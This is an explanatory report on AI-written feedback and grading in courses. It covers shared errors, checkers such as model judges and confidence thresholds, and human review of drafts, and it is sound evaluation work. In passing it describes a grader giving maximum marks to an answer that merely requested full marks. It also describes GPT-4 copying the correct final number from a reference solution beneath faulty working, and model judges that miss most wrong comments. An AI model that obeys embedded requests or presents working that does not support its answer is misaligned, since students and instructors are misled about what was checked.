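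The AI tutor may have helped students keep trying, but teachers were better at helping them master hard problems and at reducing stress. The teachers may have chosen better hints or noticed when a student was stuck, though the trial's design makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Their advantage did not come from telling students what to write, since both the AI and the teachers gave hints without revealing answers.

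*StudentBench* (2026) found no such gap when it compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Learning gains with AI and human tutors were equivalent, even though the human tutors taught one-to-one in live video calls and the AI tutors had little guidance on how to teach. People preparing for the GRE are usually older than the Cambridge students and have a clear reason to persist, which may make them easier for an AI to teach. The two experiments also used different tools and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do rule out a general claim that AI tutors are worse.

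Checking for accuracy misses other aspects of quality, such as pacing. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) is a test built from real one-to-one maths tutoring sessions. Experienced teachers marked moments when a tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. The test gives a model the conversation up to that point and examines what it does next. Either choice could produce a mathematically correct reply.

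Reducing one kind of error can weaken another part of the feedback. When Berkeley's programming course moved to the version of its tutor that first picks likely misconceptions, the share of comments that didn't reveal the answer rose from about 89% to nearly 100%, according to *The Missing Evaluation Axis*. But on later assignments the comments gave students less to act on, which may leave beginners unsure what to do next.

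The length of AI feedback seems to depend more on how a course sets up its system than on any fixed tendency of AI models. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, reports that in the project on marking psychology assignments described earlier, AI feedback was three to eight times as long as the original assessors' feedback. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length, staff and students in focus groups found it difficult to tell its feedback from the assessors'. The models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* wrote less than instructors, averaging 23–28 words compared with the instructors' 59.

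The Munich messages also varied in what they taught, even when they were correct. Several students chose the mean and median as measures of central tendency but left out the mode. One was told only which options were right and wrong and reminded to check every option, while another got definitions of all three measures. Of 276 messages the researchers analysed closely, 97% explained why the answer was right or wrong, 44% explained the underlying concept and 21% suggested how students could monitor their own work.

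### One cause behind many errors

Two recurring mistakes produced 64 of the 167 faulty messages in Munich, and the four most common produced 88, more than half. These are shared faults, meaning errors with a single cause that appear in many students' feedback. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced no errors.

The last column of the table suggests where an instructor could have tried a correction. Herklotz and colleagues did not test these changes.

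| Topic of the question | What went wrong | Faulty messages | Where to try a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | GPT-4 used an earlier table instead of the new one | 34 | the task text in the prompt |
| Predicting vacation spending | GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable as a number of children | 30 | the variable's definition in the solution |
| Chi-squared statistic | GPT-4 showed one formula and explained another | 14 | the method described in the solution |
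| Regression coefficient | GPT-4 rejected an amount in euros because the solution used cents | 10 | the list of acceptable answers |

The vacation question shows how a reference solution can protect the final answer without protecting the explanation. The variable for children was 1 for a household with any children and 0 for a household with none. One message instead used the value 2 for a household with two children and gave this calculation:

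259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

The left-hand side actually equals 878.64. The message gives 945.36, which is what the student would get by correctly using 1. GPT-4 probably took the right result from the instructor's solution and added its own incorrect working. An automatic check of the final number would have passed the message, but a student trying to follow the working would have learned the wrong method or got lost in the arithmetic.

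The researchers found these faults by reading the messages after the exam. Students gave little sign that anything was wrong. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of those who rated the feedback called it rather or very useful. Students could ask questions about each message on the platform, but very rarely did. The exam didn't count towards a grade but took place near the end of the course, so students could have relied on a wrong explanation in the real exam. Herklotz and colleagues do not report giving the students a correction.

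Running several copies of a model does not remove this risk. In AlGhamdi's experiment, Claude Code split 60 exam papers among ten copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked at the same time and could not communicate. All ten used the same model and the same three rubric files, so a weakness in either could affect every batch. Three faults recurred across papers:

- The model gave credit for keywords when the answer showed no real understanding.
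- It misread which option a student had finally chosen after correcting a multiple-choice answer.
- It looked at the wrong part of a hand-drawn diagram.

Ten human graders would have shared the rubric too, but they would have been less likely to share the same difficulty with crossed-out answers.

### Nine teaching assistants or one model

To see what changes when one AI model replaces several graders, suppose a course has 900 students and nine TAs, each of whom comments on the work of 100 students. Any grader, human or AI, has a 5% chance of misreading a particular criterion, and one who does gives all of their students a wrong comment. The TAs make their mistakes independently.

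The expected number of students affected is the same in both cases:

- nine TAs: 9 × 100 × 0.05 = 45
- one model: 900 × 0.05 = 45

Each student's risk of getting wrong comments is 5% whether nine TAs or one model gives the feedback, but the number of students affected at once differs. The chance that all nine TAs read the criterion correctly is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so there is a 37% chance that at least one group gets wrong comments. The chance that all nine misread it is 0.05⁹, about two in a trillion. With one model, there is a 95% chance that no student gets wrong comments and a 5% chance that every student does.

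| Students with a wrong comment | Chance with nine TAs | Chance with one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 95% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 0 |
| 200 | 6.3% | 0 |
| 300 to 800 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 900 | about 2 in a trillion | 5% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of affected students typically falls from its average of 45. With the TAs, it is 100 × √(9 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 65 students. With the model, it is 900 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 196, three times as large. In general, if one grader replaces n independent graders of equal-sized groups, and all are equally reliable, the average stays the same and the standard deviation is multiplied by √n.

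The 5% risk also accumulates over a semester. If a course has 20 such criteria and the model's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one fault reaches the whole cohort is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the TAs, some group will almost certainly get a wrong comment at some point, but it is still extremely unlikely that a fault will reach everyone.

The gap is smaller in real courses than in this example. TAs share a rubric and a briefing, so a badly worded criterion could mislead several of them. A model's fault may also affect only the students whose answers trigger it. The quartile fault appeared in almost half of the messages about that question, which would be roughly 450 students in a course of 900. The fault with euros and cents affected only students who had expressed the amount differently from the solution.

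Some shared faults may mostly affect the students for whom they matter most. The AI marks for psychology assignments tended towards the middle of the range, which affected weak and strong work most. One of the researchers told the University of Cambridge that this makes AI "least accurate precisely where assessment decisions matter most", such as the boundary between a pass and a fail.

The example also assumes that the model and the TAs have the same error rate. If the model's chance of misreading a criterion were only 2%, the expected number of affected students would fall from 45 to 18, but there would still be a 2% chance that all 900 got the wrong comment. The lower expected number is better when the error is a minor one in a practice exercise, but when the comment wrongly explains an idea that the next course builds on, an instructor might reasonably accept more errors overall to avoid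 misleading an entire cohort.

### Correcting a shared fault

Correcting the cause of a shared fault can correct everyone's feedback at once. In Munich, the instructor could have specified that 0.3021 euros and 30 cents are both acceptable and that the variable for children takes only the values 0 and 1, then run the feedback again. With nine TAs, an instructor would first have to find out which of them had misread the criterion, and that TA would then have to rewrite the comments one by one.

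At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured in the operating systems course, the small model would need about 11 hours on one machine to write new comments for 900 students, while one TA would need 25 hours to rewrite comments for 100 students. A provider's servers can write comments for many students at once, which would shorten the wait.

Rerunning the model can produce different feedback on the same work, so a course that replaced every comment might introduce errors into messages that had been correct. It would be safer to replace only the feedback on the affected question and then check a sample of it. Replacing the feedback isn't enough for students who have already acted on it. Someone who has rewritten a correct answer or learned a wrong method needs to be told that the earlier message was mistaken.

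### New faults from changes to the system

A course that has corrected its shared faults can acquire new ones when something changes, and it cannot always avoid the change. Microsoft withdrew GPT-4 from its Azure cloud service in June 2025, as Ippisch and colleagues note, so a course that relied on that model there had to move to another. The new model might be better in general but misapply a criterion that the old one applied correctly.

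In the nine-TA example, each new version of the model could misread the criterion. If each version has an independent 5% chance of misreading it, the chance that at least one of four versions does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A TA who has understood a criterion will usually still understand it for the rest of the semester, although courses sometimes get new TAs.

A change to the prompt affects every student. The Berkeley redesign reduced revealed answers throughout the course, but it also made hints on later assignments less practical for everyone. Heickal and Lan kept their prompts fixed across all 17 programming labs. That avoided new faults from rewording, but any weakness in the prompts lasted the whole semester.

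A fault can also appear when the course changes, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Some comments that programming students voted "Poor" referred to an old software version. The researchers thought that giving the model the examples in the course materials could have shown it what the course expected. The quartile fault in Munich arose in a similar way within a single exam, when a later question introduced a new table and GPT-4 kept using the earlier one.

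An overall error rate can hide a fault concentrated in one question. Suppose a model writes one feedback message to each of 900 students on each of ten questions, or 9,000 messages in total. The old version makes 630 errors, a rate of 7%, spread evenly over the questions. The new version makes 270, a rate of 3%, but all of them are on one question. An instructor who looked only at the overall rate would approve the new version, even though the share of students who get a wrong message on that question has risen from 7% to 30%.

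## Automatic checks before release

A course can use software to check each AI comment before the student sees it and hold back any that look wrong, so that staff can review them. The software will also make mistakes. Because most AI comments are sound, even a checker that rarely flags a sound comment can hold back far more sound comments than wrong ones.

### How to measure a checker

Three figures describe how well a checker works:

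- Recall is the share of wrong comments that it flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound comments that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are wrong.

Suppose 10,000 comments contain 200 errors, with no more than one in any comment. A checker flags 70% of the wrong comments and 10% of the sound ones:

- wrong comments flagged: 0.70 × 200 = 140
- sound comments flagged: 0.10 × 9,800 = 980
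- all comments flagged: 140 + 980 = 1,120
- precision: 140 ÷ 1,120 = 12.5%
- errors that still reach students: 200 − 140 = 60

Seven out of eight flagged comments are therefore correct. Staff can release the other 8,880 straight away, and about 0.7% of those are wrong, compared with 2% before the check. Reading the flagged comments at two minutes each would take staff about 37 hours. They could have the model rewrite the flagged comments instead, but that would risk adding errors to the 980 that have none.

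Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's value. This checker classifies 8,960 of the 10,000 comments correctly, or 89.6%. A checker that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly but catch no errors.

Most checkers give each comment a score, and course staff set the threshold for a warning. The rates in the table are invented, and the middle row is the example above.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Comments flagged | Precision | Errors that reach students | Reading time |
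|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 276 | 29% | 120 | 9 h |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 1,120 | 12.5% | 60 | 37 h |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 3,120 | 5.8% | 20 | 104 h |

Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold means reading about 14 more comments for each extra error caught, and moving from the middle to the strict one means reading 50 more. A course could also use different thresholds for different types of comment. Comments that tell students they are right should get the stricter one, because students find mistaken praise especially hard to spot.

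Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), which ranges from 0 to 1. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* reviews a 2024 experiment by Jia and colleagues on software project reports. The best hallucination detector in that experiment, a version of ChatGPT-3.5 with extra training, had an F1 of 0.572.

An F1 score depends heavily on how common errors are. The checker in the example has an F1 of 0.21. Jia and colleagues found that 23.5% of GPT-4's sentences were hallucinated. If the same share of comments were wrong in the example, the checker's F1 would be 0.69. A detector tested on feedback with many errors will therefore have a much lower F1 on feedback that is mostly right.

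### Comparing the comment with a reference solution

The simplest check looks for contradictions between the comment and the instructor's reference solution. Ordinary software can do this for numerical and multiple-choice questions. It catches comments that state the wrong result or reject a right answer, as long as it recognises equivalent answers such as 0.3021 euros and 30 cents. But it checks only the result, so it would miss incorrect working like that in the Munich message about vacation spending.

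Comparing a longer answer with the correct solution requires a model, which can still overlook mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Its scores for style were close to those of the human examiners, but its scores for substance were far too high because it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had listed.

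### Running the code or redoing the calculation

Programming courses can test some comments by running code. If a comment proposes a change to the student's program, software can apply the change and check whether the program passes the course's tests. If the comment is a test case, the instructor's correct program should pass it and the student's program should fail it.

In the Python course that Heickal and Lan studied, running the instructor's program before release would have caught every false alarm among the test cases. A plain-language hint can't be run, but a course could require a test case with each hint and release the hint only if running the instructor's program confirms the test case. The hint might still misdescribe the fault that the test exposes.

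The course's tests can be faulty too. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes a safeguard used when preparing programming exercises to train AI models. The software accepts an exercise only if a correct program passes its tests and several deliberately faulty programs fail them. In one exercise about a bank account, one faulty program accepts an amount of zero and another restores the old balance when the account reopens. An instructor could check the course's tests the same way, with faulty programs based on a few typical student mistakes.

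In subjects with calculations, software can redo each step of the working, which would have exposed the faulty sum in the Munich message. Redoing the steps doesn't show whether the calculation suits the question, so the software would pass a correctly calculated mean where the student needed a median.

Researchers have also tested explanations by checking whether they help another model repair the student's program. In *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (2023), a second model tries the repair several times with the explanation in its prompt. The system releases the feedback only if enough of the repaired programs are free of syntax errors and exactly match the proposed fix.

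*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023) tested hints on a simulated student before releasing them. GPT-4 wrote a hint and a detailed explanation, and the weaker GPT-3.5 played a student using the explanation to fix the program. About 95% of the hints that passed were good, and the system released a hint in more than 70% of cases. GPT-4 was a worse simulated student because it tended to fix the program even when the explanation was wrong. A more capable model can therefore be a worse checker, and current models would probably be poor substitutes for a struggling beginner.

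### Generating several answers and comparing them

A system can also process the same submission several times and flag it if the results disagree. This check, known as self-consistency, needs no reference solution. It catches mistakes the model makes only some of the time but misses those it makes every time.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven openly available models whether student answers in chemistry and other sciences met particular rubric items, putting each question to each model five times. All five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the majority verdict was right only about three-quarters of the time. Even if the majority had been wrong in every split case, the verdicts would still have been unanimous and wrong in about 14% of all cases, and a check for agreement would miss those errors.

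Repeated grading can still help a course decide which answers a person should review. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, had three models repeatedly grade 46 students' answers to 130 questions and exercises, then had people regrade the uncertain cases. They found that this substantially improved reliability. The two results are compatible, since correcting errors that vary between repetitions helps even if errors that recur each time remain.

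To use this check on comments, course staff would have to pick out a specific claim to compare, such as whether the answer is right or which misconception the student has.

### Using a second model as a judge

A model judge reads the task, the submission and the comment, usually with a rubric, and returns a verdict or a score. It can look for problems that running code would miss, such as a comment that gives away the answer or has an unsuitable tone. But it may approve comments it should reject.

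In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, o1 not only overrated its own comments but also gave the TAs' comments lower scores than the human raters did. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. For the overall score, o1 agreed with the humans much less than the humans agreed with one another.

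| What the raters judged | Kappa between o1 and humans | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the comment identified the student's mistake | 0.14–0.28 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Whether the comment kept the answer hidden | 0.53–0.63 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Overall score | 0.31–0.41 | 0.55–0.58 |

The judge was therefore better at detecting revealed answers than missed errors. Part of the gap may be because the human raters had discussed their disagreements over three practice rounds, while o1 had only the rubric.

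Other small comparisons give mixed results on how reliable AI judges are. In *MAGIC* (2025), o4-mini compared AI and human feedback on essays and tended to prefer the AI's. Its kappa with human judgments was 0.14, compared with 0.58 between two humans, but the test had only 12 pairs of comments. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o rated 30 pieces of feedback to trainee surgeons. On whether the advice was actionable, its agreement with humans was 0.79, about the same as the 0.76 between two humans. This test was easier in one respect, because a judge can recognise actionable advice without knowing whether it is correct.

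Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, come closest to testing the kind of check a course would need. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge one another's comments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones.

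A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%. For 26% of the invalid comments, none of the judges objected, so no voting rule could have caught them.

The next table applies these rates to the 10,000 comments and 200 errors in the earlier example. The rates in the first row are slightly better than a typical judge's.

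| Checker | Wrong comments flagged | Sound comments flagged | Errors that reach students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 25% recall and a 4% false-positive rate | 50 | 392 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 107 | 1,588 | 93 |
| At least four of 14 judges object | 62 | 441 | 138 |

All three let through more errors than the checker in the example. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a course would have to test that on its own comments.

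Judges can be more useful for estimating an overall error rate than for finding individual errors. Let g be the share of comments that are sound, s the share of sound comments that the judge approves, and r its recall. The judge's approval rate, a, is then:

a = g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Rearranging this gives g = (a − 1 + r) ÷ (s + r − 1). With s = 0.96 and r = 0.25, the divisor is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of g by almost five points. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting all the models' rates together. With human labels for comments from five of the models, they could estimate the share of another model's comments that were valid to within 1.2 percentage points. Such an estimate could help a course choose a model, but it doesn't show which comments are wrong.

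### Checkers built for feedback

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker designed specifically for feedback. The checker can approve a comment, have a new one generated or choose the best of several. Among other things, it looks for comments that contradict themselves, the student's work or known facts. Three researchers labelled 200 AI comments on computer science assignments to train and test the checker.

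Without extra training, the four OpenAI models the team tried were poor at finding hallucinations. Their kappa with the human labels was 0.12 to 0.43, compared with an average of 0.70 for the human coders. On the quality of the content, such as whether a comment was specific, their agreement with the humans was close to zero. Training GPT-4.1 on 100 labelled comments brought its overall agreement to about the human level. But on hallucinations, the most important check, its kappa was 0.36, still below the 0.43 of the best untrained model, o3-pro.

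The comparison with humans is also uncertain. The human figures come from a practice set of only 16 comments. The coders could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro when looking for hallucinations, which may have made those two models seem more reliable than they were.

The paper reports F1 scores for hallucinations of 0.52 to 0.70 for the untrained models and 0.83 for humans. These scores appear to average the F1 for wrong comments with the F1 for sound ones, so they don't clearly show progress on the 0.572 from 2024. A checker that flagged nothing would still score between 0.4 and 0.5 by that method.

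Instructors can also build checks from their own corrections. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the instructor edits one AI comment and the software turns the edit into a rule for the others. An edit might produce the rule "when the comment contains the corrected line of code, replace the line with a question". The instructor can adjust the rule and see which comments it affects.

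In a trial with 16 instructors, the resulting feedback met 91% of their criteria, compared with 57% for a version that stated the criteria in ordinary language. A model still determines where each rule applies, so the instructor has to check for cases it gets wrong.

### Why two models can agree on a wrong comment

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but models' mistakes overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

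A judge that makes the same mistake as the first model will approve its incorrect comment. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. Style can also bias judges. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* cites research in which judges favoured text they found predictable. Models with similar training data write in similar ways, so a judge from another company may still favour AI comments.

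A flaw in the prompt can also mislead both models. If the Munich solution didn't make clear that the variable for children could only be 0 or 1, a second model reading it could easily make the same mistake as the first.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

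n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster systems for judging work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these systems, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the apparent errors. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge. Mixing families seems worthwhile, as long as course staff don't treat a panel's unanimous judgment as proof that it is correct.

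Running code or redoing a calculation gives a result that doesn't depend on how a model reads the task, but a person must have supplied or checked the expected result. If a model writes both the comment and the test, one misreading of the task can produce a wrong comment and a test that supports it. Comments on an essay's argument usually have no outside test.

### Withholding low-confidence comments

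A system can release the comments with high confidence scores and send the rest to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that comments with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on grades for short answers in a data mining course at Stockholm University. The model calculates how likely each possible grade is and uses the highest probability as its confidence. A setting adjusts how extreme the probabilities are so that they match how often the model is right. If the confidence is below a threshold, a teacher grades the answer. The model's grade was wrong by two or more marks on 12 of the 180 test answers.

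| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 |

At the middle threshold, the teacher read 16.1% of the answers and caught 9 of the 12 large errors (75%). Because there were so few large errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%.

When Raikote and colleagues calibrated the model on exams from earlier years, it was overconfident on the new exam. They therefore used 796 of the new exam's 976 graded answers for training and calibration, and the other 180 for the test. In a course of that size, the method would save little marking unless far fewer graded answers were enough.

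The share of work that a course can safely automate varies widely. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the system graded 35% to 65% of answers at expert level, depending on the dataset, and left the rest to people. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report lower figures using only confidence ratings generated by the models. If a course wanted no more than 10% of the automatic verdicts to be wrong, the larger models could handle an average of 31% of verdicts in one dataset and 17% or less in the other two.

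The threshold also has to suit the model. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that 86% of the confidence scores they pooled were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged very little. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that, to limit errors, chose its threshold using a separate set of answers, which is safer than guessing.

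Withholding uncertain comments doesn't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. One version of the Stockholm grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was just a request for full marks. A high-confidence grade can also come with a wrong comment. In the Stockholm system, a separate model writes the comments because those from the trained grader were often unreliable.

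### Rerunning old submissions after every change

A course can check whether a new model or prompt has introduced a fault by rerunning a fixed set of old submissions after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set that covers the main tasks and past failures. Software reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change, and compares the results with earlier ones. The new comments on a submission can be worded differently as long as they still meet the same requirements.

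For a course, those requirements could be simple. Each old submission could come with a note of what a good comment must do, such as naming a particular misconception or accepting 0.3021 euros as correct. The set of submissions should include good answers as well as bad ones, because bad answers alone would not reveal new false alarms.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents match a search, and measured how often an updated model got a case wrong that the old version got right. With one prompt, 2.3% of cases got worse when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced version 3.7. Another prompt made these errors much more common for nearly all model families. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal, including the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted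 which cases an update would make worse.

The results need to be broken down by question or type of mistake. *CASPER* (2026) recommends comparing groups of similar cases, because individual results vary too much and an overall average can hide a fault in one group. In the earlier example, a breakdown would show that the new version made fewer errors overall but made all of them on one question.

The number of old submissions used for testing determines which faults are likely to appear. If a fault affects a share p of the answers to a question, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen submissions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 submissions, a fault that affects 10% of answers has an 88% chance of appearing, but one that affects 2% has only a 33% chance. Raising the chance for the rarer fault to 95% takes 149 submissions. A person or a reliable automatic check must also recognise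 the fault when it appears.

Rerunning the set is also worthwhile when nothing has visibly changed. In a small trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected that the provider had changed something without notice, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference. A new assignment has no old submissions to rerun, so its instructor would have to write some sample answers. Students may still make mistakes that the samples don't include.

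## Instructor approval before feedback is sent

The main argument for approving feedback before release is that a person who reads every draft can catch errors that nobody thought to write a check for. Three trials in 2025 tested this arrangement in real courses. They provide good evidence that AI drafts lead TAs to give more feedback, and weaker evidence that students learn more from it. None directly measured how often staff notice that a draft is wrong.

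### What the reviewer sees and can do

In the first trial, maths teachers supervised LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in live chats on Eedi, a British learning platform. In the second, TAs at the University of Michigan used a system called FeedbackWriter to comment on economics essays. In the third, a browser extension showed draft homework comments to TAs in the Princeton machine learning course described earlier.

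| | LearnLM on Eedi | FeedbackWriter | Princeton extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 17 maths teachers | 11 TAs | 11 TAs |
| What the reviewer sees | a draft of the next chat message | highlighted sentences, a judgment and two possible comments for each rubric item | one short draft comment, after grading |
| Choices | approve, edit or rewrite | insert, edit, regenerate or ignore a comment, or reverse the judgment | use, edit or ignore |
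| What the software logs | the draft, the tutor's action and the final message | each action and its time | whether the TA gave feedback, its length and the time spent |

All three systems require a person to act before an AI comment reaches the student, but some require less effort than others. An Eedi tutor could send a finished message just by approving it. FeedbackWriter leaves its comment boxes empty, so a TA has to pick a suggestion and insert it. Its designers hoped this would discourage over-reliance. The Princeton extension hides the draft until the TA clicks a button to confirm that grading is done.

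Instructors can see from the logs how often reviewers change drafts and what they change, but not whether a reviewer read a draft properly. A TA who checks a sound draft and a TA who approves it unread leave the same entry, so a high approval rate can mean good drafts or inattentive reviewers. The recorded times help a little, since a TA who approves a 200-word comment in two seconds can't have read it properly.

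### Teachers supervising an AI tutor

In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot with 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. Human tutors ran the sessions and could ask the AI for possible replies as they worked. Students whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* about who benefits most from such support. They found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools.

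In the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the AI drafted every message and a human tutor supervised. The trial ran for seven weeks in five UK secondary schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The students worked through multiple-choice questions on Eedi, where each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help.

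The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. Students saw the same screen either way, though they knew beforehand that tutors might use AI.

LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to guide the student with short questions without giving the answer. The model therefore rarely had to diagnose the mistake itself, a large advantage it wouldn't have with a history essay.

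| Share of students who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the original question. On the last measure, students did 5.5 points better after a LearnLM chat than after a chat with a tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 93.6%.

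Eedi's *AI in Education #7* offers the explanation that the experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly, while LearnLM kept asking students to examine their own reasoning. Some tutors said they had picked up ideas from the drafts. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. The share is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Among the 926 drafts they edited or rewrote, the median change was 59 characters.

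Pacing was the most common reason for the edits, accounting for 44.3% of them. LearnLM often kept questioning students who already had the answer. In one case it asked a student to explain why the chosen option was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a brief explanation. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. One described students who felt they had understood and wanted to know, "Can I go now?"

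Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, and 33.6% corrected a message's facts or context or, in most cases, made it clearer. For example, a tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with a question about how many students were in the class.

The researchers report factual errors in five of LearnLM's drafts, or 0.1% of the total. Three misstated something from the exchange, such as which option the student had picked. Another had Chinese characters in an English sentence. The fifth contained a question about whether a student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Because the tutor changed only one character, the draft counts towards the 76.4% that tutors sent with "zero or minimal edits".

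The 0.1% may also understate the error rate. The paper says in places that the researchers audited all the drafts, but its methods and appendix describe a search for errors only among the edited ones. All five errors were in those 926 drafts, a rate of 0.5%. Dividing by all 3,617 drafts assumes that the 2,691 that tutors approved unchanged contained no errors, but any error a tutor missed would be among them.

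The count therefore shows how many errors tutors caught, and the number they missed depends on how good they were at catching them:

| If tutors caught this share of errors | Errors in all drafts | Errors sent to students |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 6 | about 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 |

Even in the last row, only 1.4% of the drafts would have been wrong, which is lower than most of the error rates reported earlier for feedback generators. The trial doesn't establish that the model was very accurate, though it may well have been, given how much information its prompt contained. The trial also doesn't show how many errors reached students.

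The study also does not show what supervision added, because no students received LearnLM's messages unsupervised. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* nevertheless presents the results as a sign that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The students who did so well were reading messages that a qualified teacher had checked and, in about a quarter of cases, changed. Without the tutors, some students would have faced more questions than they had patience for, but it is unknown whether they would have learned less.

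A larger trial will not settle this either. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a plan to assign about 1,200 students in ten UK schools to one of four groups for the whole trial. One group gets fixed content, one gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor. In one AI group, the tutor is given only the current question and misconception. In the other, it is also given the student's history. The main outcome is a standardised maths test, which is a much better measure than whether students answer the next question on the platform correctly.

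According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial began with 1,525 students. The company expected results by September 2026. But a human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups, so the trial will again compare supervised AI with human tutors.

### Essay comments that show their reasoning

FeedbackWriter breaks the work into smaller pieces. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes its use in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 TAs, where each essay had to satisfy about 35 rubric items. For each item, GPT-4o did the following:

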